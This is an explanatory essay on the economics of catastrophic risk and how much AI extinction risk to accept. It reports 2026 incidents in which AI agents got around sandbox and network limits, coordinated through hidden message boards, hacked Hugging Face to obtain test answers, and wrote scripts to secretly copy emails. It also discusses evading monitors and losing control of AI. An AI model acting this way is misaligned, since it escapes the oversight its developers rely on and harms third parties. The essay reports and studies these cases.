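|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% of consumption | 0.11% of consumption |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1.00% | 91% |

When the possible loss is small, the expected loss is a good guide to how much is worth paying to avoid it. The expected loss is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the amount worth paying rises from half of all consumption to nine tenths. As the possible loss approaches 100 percent, the amount worth paying also approaches 100 percent of consumption, however small the probability of the loss.

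### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this kind of utility function with uncertainty about how bad the future could be, and called the result the dismal theorem. The simplest version of the argument is as follows.

1. Let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. If we knew how widely Y could vary, it would follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.
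2. Nobody knows how widely it could vary. Researchers have to estimate this from a limited number of past observations, which include few disasters or none.
3. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into one with a fat tail, in which worse outcomes become rarer only slowly. With eleven observations, an outcome ten standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about one in a million. Under the normal distribution, the chance is less than one in 10^23.
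4. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls. If Y falls by 20 instead of 10, the probability density shrinks by a factor of no more than about 2,000, but with η at 2 the value of an extra dollar grows by a factor of nearly 500 million.
5. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and more observations don't help as long as their number is finite.

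Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything it has to make the future slightly safer, which Weitzman does not recommend. The infinity comes from levels of consumption at which nobody could live, since a fall of 10 in Y leaves each person with less than a hundredth of a percent of what they have now. He therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone is dead, and derives it from something like the value of a statistical life, but for a whole civilization.

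Nobody knows that value. Weitzman values a statistical life at very roughly 100 times consumption per person, and thinks the figure for civilization is presumably much higher. In one of his examples, the figure for civilization is 1,000 times consumption per person, and a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5 percent probability. Society should then be willing to give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid it. By the same formula, the share is 33 percent if the multiple is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000.

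Weitzman was writing about climate change. He averaged 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and allowed for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing ground. He estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He calls these estimates "unbelievably crude" and argues that the uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the less we know about extreme outcomes, the more weight we should give them.

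### What the theorem depends on

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains the theorem with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. Considering rarer earthquakes would usually change the rule only a little. Where the theorem holds, the safe distance would keep growing as planners considered rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so no distance would be best.

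Nordhaus replies that this happens only under special conditions. The harm has to become infinite as consumption approaches zero, which he considers unrealistic. Suppose the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero if it hit. With the usual utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thinks societies do tolerate a tiny probability of total disaster when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

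The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. Nordhaus estimated its fatness from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He used an exponent that is higher when larger falls become rarer more quickly. If the exponent is 3, which is within the range of his estimates, the theorem holds only if risk aversion, η, is at least 4, and economists usually put η lower.

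This evidence seems weaker than the asteroid example. For falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate of the exponent is only 2.36, with a margin of error of at least 0.75, so an η of about 2.6 might be enough. These were also national disasters, during which other countries could still send food and buy exports, whereas a collapse of the whole world economy would leave no other country to do so.

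Nordhaus also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. The size of a possible loss should affect the budget only if spending can make the loss less likely or less severe. If no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, for example, they should not affect how much we spend, however terrible an impact would be.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) shows what happens if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point. He compares two distributions for future warming. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045 percent with the thin tail and 1.7 percent with the fat one. He assumes that warming of T degrees leaves 1/(1 + T) of today's consumption, which is much harsher than the assumption in most climate models. The table gives the expected value of an extra dollar relative to its value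 today, calculated from his formulas with η at 2.

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption left at that point | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 12.5% | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 10°C | 9.1% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6.3% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

Surprisingly, Pindyck finds that the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one when the limit is 7°C. But moving the limit to 15°C raises the thin-tail figure by only about 10 percent and the fat-tail figure by 70 percent. This supports a point Weitzman made in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his reply to an earlier version of Nordhaus's argument. Economists can easily remove the infinity, he wrote, but their answer then depends on exactly how they removed it.

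On balance, the critics are right that fat tails don't oblige anyone to spend everything. Weitzman is also right that a precise budget for preventing a global catastrophe deserves little confidence, because it can depend mainly on a number somebody chose for convenience. Nordhaus's later article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

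### Several catastrophes at once

The discussion so far has been about a single catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three independent catastrophes each have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and preventing each one costs 30 percent of today's consumption. We can score each plan using Weitzman's formula, with η at 2 and civilization worth 100 times consumption per person. Certain survival with today's consumption scores 100, and extinction scores 0.

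| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption left | Chance of survival | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 98.0% | 97.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 99.0% | 97.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 91.0 |

Preventing any one of the three losses takes 30 percent of people's consumption, and is better than doing nothing. Preventing a second is slightly worse than stopping at one, because people who have already given up 30 percent find the next 30 percent harder to spare. Preventing all three removes the whole risk but leaves people so poor that preventing none would be better. If preventing each loss cost only 10 percent, preventing all three would be best.

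Comparing catastrophes one at a time can therefore produce budgets that are each reasonable but together unaffordable. Martin and Pindyck's example includes seven catastrophes: a virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reports that the best choice among them depends in a complex way on how risk-averse and how patient society is.

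### The case for refusing any risk of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argue that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to risks of ruin, meaning harm that is both global and irreversible. Someone who keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined, as the gambler was, and no earlier winnings can make up for it. They would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce such a risk. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could cause harm that spreads worldwide.

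Small risks of extinction add up when governments accept them repeatedly. A 1-in-10,000 chance may look negligible to a government deciding on one project. But if governments accepted one such project every year, the chance of extinction would reach 63 percent over 10,000 years. Each decision might pass its own cost-benefit test, especially if officials gave little weight to the distant future, yet nobody would have decided to accept the total risk.

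A ban on risks of ruin is hard to use as a rule for choosing between policies, though, because every option carries some such risk. Weitzman raises this problem about his own theorem, which he describes as a "generalized precautionary principle", and wonders whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress. He also asks how to compare the dangers of climate change with those of the proposed remedies, including nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). If one plan has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in ruin and another has a 0.2 percent chance, a rule that forbids both gives no reason to choose the safer one.

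Taleb and his co-authors can answer that they forbid only global and irreversible harm, which excludes most everyday risks. But somebody still has to decide when a conceivable path to ruin is likely enough to count. Weitzman considered the same crops and judged a disaster extremely unlikely, because evolution has already produced countless genetic combinations over millions of years and the survivors should be hard to displace. He may be wrong, but the disagreement is about probability, so applying the rule still requires estimating it.

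Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help either. Every available choice carries some chance of ruin, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one-in-ten chance has the same expected loss as a one-in-a-billion chance. We could avoid this by always choosing the lowest probability of ruin and considering costs only to break ties. But then we would be back to Nordhaus's asteroid example, where the world spends $10 trillion to remove a risk that will almost certainly never matter. Giving ruin a very large but finite negative value avoids both problems, and returns us to cost-benefit analysis.

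Accepting the argument about repetition does not require a ban. A society could limit the total risk of ruin it will accept over all time and count the risk of each decision against that limit. To keep a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly hazards must add up to no more than about 10.5 percentage points. If the hazard halves every decade, it can start at about 0.5 percent a year. If it never falls, any hazard above zero will eventually exceed the limit.

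### How far prevention should go

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, still applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), but suggested ways to use it when nobody knows the probabilities. One is to work backwards from the budget to the probability that would justify it. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, and the money would remove the whole risk. The spending makes sense only if the yearly chance of disaster is at least 1 in 10 million. If scientists think the chance is closer to 1 in 10,000, the government is probably spending too little, even though nobody can give an exact figure.

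Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, also takes a middle position in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He rejects a general rule of precaution because precautions create new risks. But he accepts paying more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy home insurance. This is consistent with the earlier table of prices, in which risk-averse people should pay about 8 percent of their consumption to avoid an expected loss of 0.9 percent.

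Weitzman's practical advice is similar. He wants economists to keep calculating under many assumptions, trust conclusions that hold under most of them, and tell governments openly when the answer depends on guesses about extremes. He adds that waiting to learn more is a good strategy only if we can still reverse the damage by then.

None of these positions requires zero risk. Irreversibility can justify spending many times the expected loss, and it makes a hazard that never declines unacceptable to anyone who wants civilization to last. But the hazard can approach zero without reaching it, and at some point the next reduction will cost more than it is worth. Weitzman mentions asteroids of a size that strikes the Earth about once in a hundred million years. If a fatal strike of that kind were the only danger left, civilization would still have a 99 percent chance of surviving another million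 years. A society that also faced a 0.1 percent yearly hazard it could control should deal with that hazard first.

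## Can AI failures be corrected after they happen?

People can repair most of the harm AI systems do today, much as they repair the harm from theft. If a chatbot quotes the wrong price, the company can refund the customer, and if an AI coding tool introduces a fault, a programmer can remove it. For failures like these, it makes sense to stop paying for prevention when it costs more than the harm it avoids. This makes less sense for a failure that nobody could correct, and researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause one.

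### Which AI failures resemble crime

The reasoning about crime works best when losses are bounded, numerous, independent and repairable.

| Failure | Possible size | Can people repair it? | Do past cases show how often it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using AI-written messages | Usually bounded | Mostly, with refunds | Yes |
| Faulty AI-written code | Usually bounded | Mostly, by restoring an earlier version | Yes |
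| Hacking by AI systems | Bounded so far | Partly, since nobody can recall stolen data | To some extent |
| A weapon built with AI help that causes mass casualties | Perhaps millions of deaths | Not for the victims | Hardly |
| Permanent loss of control over a highly capable system | Possibly everyone | No | No |

An attack that killed a million people would be irreversible for the dead, but the survivors could still change the law and try to prevent another attack. A permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to do that.

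People also use "loss of control" for much milder events. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel applies the term whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That includes a runaway test that engineers shut down the same day. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), distinguishes unauthorized actions that people contain from systems that nobody can regain control of, and places the recent incidents at the milder end.

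### When copies fail together

A bank can predict its fraud losses because one fraudster's success rarely causes another's. AI companies, however, run many copies of the same model, so any flaw in the model is present in every copy.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. On average, ten will fail, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that more than 25 copies fail is less than one in 50,000. But if they all come from one hidden flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail at once.

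Copies of an AI system are also poor monitors of one another. If a system misbehaves in 1 percent of its tasks and an independent monitor misses 1 percent of those cases, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor is a copy that misses all of the first system's failures, the figure is one in 100. Lelarge also assumed independent protections when explaining why the 37 percent limit should hold in practice.

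Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss a related danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When many programs rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s.

An incident in July 2026 showed how strongly copies can influence one another. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

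In messages that OpenAI published, some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. One hesitated because it had no authorization, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. The failures were therefore linked by communication between agents as well as by a shared model.

### The first attempt that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that people will not be able to correct the most important failure. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

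1. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the cause.
2. An AI system much more capable than people could, if it pursued the wrong goals, kill them or permanently prevent them from correcting it.
3. All the failures that engineers can study beforehand come from systems too weak to do this.
4. The methods they learned on weak systems must therefore work on the first system that is strong enough, without a trial that they could survive losing.

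In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can't reach the probe to repair it. They can build in an antenna for sending software updates, but it helps only if the failure leaves the antenna working. An off switch for a powerful AI has the same weakness, because it helps only if the system has not found a way around it.

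Critics object that this ignores how much people can learn from earlier, smaller failures. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that a failure people can study still differs from one that "kills the observer". Even if AI improves gradually, methods that worked on earlier systems would still have to work on systems whose failures could be fatal. One success would not be enough, because every later system of that kind would carry its own risk, and small repeated risks add up.

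The argument is convincing if its second step is true. Most of the disagreement is about that step, and about whether anyone would let such a system gain so much power before they had reason to trust it.

### The case for correcting failures as they appear

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have performed reliably in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

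Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. This includes both repair and preparation, such as early warning systems and stronger computer security. They also want most defences to be outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is stealing passwords, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be terrorist whether or not he used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of these defences to work against a misaligned AI too, meaning one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

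The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a system might behave well in unimportant jobs because it is being watched. A good record would then be weak evidence of how the system would behave with more power. They accept that AI systems sometimes deceive, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internal workings and by using better AI to detect deception.

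*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI isn't necessarily continuous with earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual. It rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because slowing down could leave defenders weaker than their adversaries.

Narayanan has since described a case in which correction might fail. In a note published in September 2026, he argues that people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they oversee enough points in the process. He thinks this could stop working if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without people, and he considers that loop a good target for regulation. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, although he thinks such a system is much further away than they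 fear.

### What failed in 2026, and what people repaired

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well several models could break into software. The models ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and attacked other companies' systems in search of answers to the test.

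They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
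| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5–8 | Staff repair the service after an outage and happen to erase the messages; agents soon start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a breach |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

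OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and about seven weeks after a team first saw warning signs. The people who led OpenAI's security response from July 5 did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

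Most of the damage could be repaired. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its servers, and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, strengthened its sandboxes, and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

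OpenAI also paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on August 26, it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal Anthropic test model hacked into three organizations during testing. Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July, a few days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

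People can respond much faster than OpenAI did in July. According to Eurasia Review, when the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its tests on July 28, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One agent had tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer had rejected it.

About two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026). Eurasia Review reports that on October 9, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, which it said had minimal real-world impact. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly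 copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized recipient, though Hindustan Times reports that it never ran them. In December, Ritika Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that companies had quickly tightened their restrictions but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with what the systems could do.

Both camps can find support in these events. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

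Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure, and that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

The July incident is weak evidence that people would correct a worse one in time. Hugging Face recovered largely because the agents were trying to get test answers and had done little lasting damage before anyone stopped them. Agents with more harmful aims could have done far more damage in eight days.

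### Do small failures reveal the chance of large ones?

Small losses from shoplifting are a good guide to future losses because next year's thefts will resemble this year's. But a permanent loss of control of AI would differ from the 2026 incidents in ways nobody has observed. Agents would have to exceed their instructions, avoid detection for long enough, and gain a position from which people could not remove them. The incidents give some evidence about the first two conditions but almost none about the third.

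The UK institute's agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, which is a useful estimate of how often small failures happen under those conditions. None of the runs led to a permanent loss of control, but 122 runs are too few to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a chance as high as 2.4 percent per run. Even a million harmless runs would rule out only chances above about three in a million, and only for similar systems in similar conditions.

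How often models fail depends heavily on the conditions. The UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it used the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. The failure rate in a test with few safeguards therefore doesn't apply directly to ordinary use, and the rate for today's models doesn't apply to much more capable ones.

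The record of known incidents also leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to two that came to light only later, an attack on the software service RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. We can't calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the models completed.

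Studying an incident closely might teach more than counting incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July attack over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the warning signs in May were outside the investigation's scope. METR has since asked for much more access, including permission to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports. With that access, investigators could test whether the cause of a small failure would also produce larger ones.

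Because there are no comparable cases, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody should base policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

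The asteroid example also shows the limits of this advice. Astronomers could keep measuring because they had years before a possible impact. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes politicians who opposed a California AI bill because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. A government can reasonably wait for observed harm before it regulates a new kind of fraud, but when the harm might be permanent, it needs evidence that is available before the harm occurs.

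### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to calculate when it is worth waiting to learn more before making a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Developers who wait can still build later, but if they build now and then discover that the wilderness was more valuable, nobody can restore it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a risk-neutral planner should count losing the option to preserve the land as a cost of building now.

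The same reasoning applies to an AI system that might do permanent harm. Suppose the system would bring $20 billion of benefits in each of the next two years, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw that would do $300 billion of irreversible harm after release. A year of testing would show whether it has the flaw.

| Policy | Average net benefit over two years |
|---|---|
| Release now | $40 billion − $30 billion = $10 billion |
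| Test for a year, then release only if safe | 90% × $20 billion = $18 billion |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then release | $20 billion − $30 billion = −$10 billion |

Releasing the system now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but testing it first is worth $8 billion more. Waiting is valuable only because the company learns something from the tests and can still change its mind. If the company could withdraw a flawed system after a year and limit the harm to $50 billion, releasing now would be worth $33 billion on average and would be better than waiting.

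Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that failures can be corrected, so the case in which the system can be withdrawn is more relevant to their view. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that anyone could withdraw a sufficiently powerful system, or that a year of tests would find the flaw, so they would want to wait much longer.

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only after some of them start using it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries may be unable to stop using it. In the model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

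Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous and that, if it is, it has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25 percent, and after ten years to about 10 percent. An industry that should avoid the technology at first might then have good reason to adopt it.

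Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the harm is proportional to the gain in productivity, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because being stuck with it would do more damage. Firms that don't bear all the harm will adopt it too fast. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since the harm may be much greater in some industries than in others.

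This model fits AI less well if each new generation of systems has new dangers. If weak AI systems run for ten years without incident, that is reassuring about those systems but much less so about a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this difference.

### What delay costs

Waiting also causes losses, and some of them are permanent. If an AI system would prevent 100,000 deaths a year by improving medicine, a year of unnecessary testing would mean 100,000 people died who could have been saved. In the $300 billion example, releasing the system immediately is better if its benefits exceed about $27 billion a year, even though the possible harm is irreversible.

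Restrictions on AI models can also weaken defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself in July, so it used Chinese models. The US government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restricting AI gains little time, because freely available models are only months behind the most advanced ones. They think governments should use those months to strengthen defences. They also fear that restrictions would escalate as AI improved, until governments controlled which research people could publish.

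However, governments can reverse some restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe American controls on encryption software, which courts and officials eventually rolled back. The controls did harm while they lasted, but encryption still became the basis of online banking and shopping. A government that wrongly delays an AI system can likewise reverse that decision later, though it can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime. If it wrongly allows a system that nobody can control, it may be unable to correct the mistake.

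## How much risk of catastrophe from AI do economic models accept?

Several researchers, most of them economists, have calculated how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept. They weigh costs against benefits, much as the shop owner did when he hired guards. Their answers range from no risk to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. They differ mainly about whose lives count, what benefits AI could bring, and how well safety work reduces the danger. Nearly all study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and they assume nobody could correct such a failure afterwards.

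### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run AI if, each year it runs, everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent but there is a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He calls his risk values "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

Jones starts from the value of a year of life. For an average American it is about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption. It brings a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth having. Both the gain and the loss apply to every later year, so the length of the future cancels out. In general, society should leave the AI on as long as

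δv ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, η. Jones uses the same kind of utility function as Weitzman, but he gives death a utility of zero, so extinction is a finite loss instead of an infinite one.

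| Risk aversion (η) | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In the model, a society with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk from the first year of AI is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and that year's gain is only 10 percent. At every value of η in the table, society should then never switch AI on.

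In a second version, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
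|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. In Jones's units, a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's consumption and 7 at unlimited consumption, so even infinite wealth makes a year only one sixth better, while each extra year of life adds that year's full utility.

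In this result, every future gain in life expectancy counts as a benefit of AI, because Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without it. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate anyway, AI would only bring that gain sooner, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Adding a pause for safety work

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds it in *The AI Dilemma*, an extension published on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI, whereas in Jones's first version growth stops when the AI does. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, this second change alone reduces the best time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

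Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, before society switches on an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low and either society discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. Low risk aversion probably favors the pause because society would then run the AI for decades and benefit from the lower risk every year.

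Longer pauses can reduce the risk much more. If safety work lowers the yearly risk by about 10 percent for each year of pause, a five-year pause cuts it to 0.6 percent and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27 percent. Houlden originally found that few cases justified any pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said the corrected version recommends pauses in some additional cases, so his original table understates the case for pausing.

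### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the yearly US output of $85,000 a person. Jones says that, spread over ten to twenty years, this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

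Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount. Another difference is that governments could see infections fall within weeks of a lockdown, but no one can observe a fall in the probability of extinction.

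In his model, the danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period, and spending x reduces its probability to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The formula is like Gordon and Loeb's exponential one, except that some of the risk remains however much is spent. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones has no measurement of α, so he tries a wide range of values.

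| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

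The best budget is smaller when spending is either very effective or very ineffective, because very effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove and very ineffective spending removes too little. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, counting only benefits to people alive now. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

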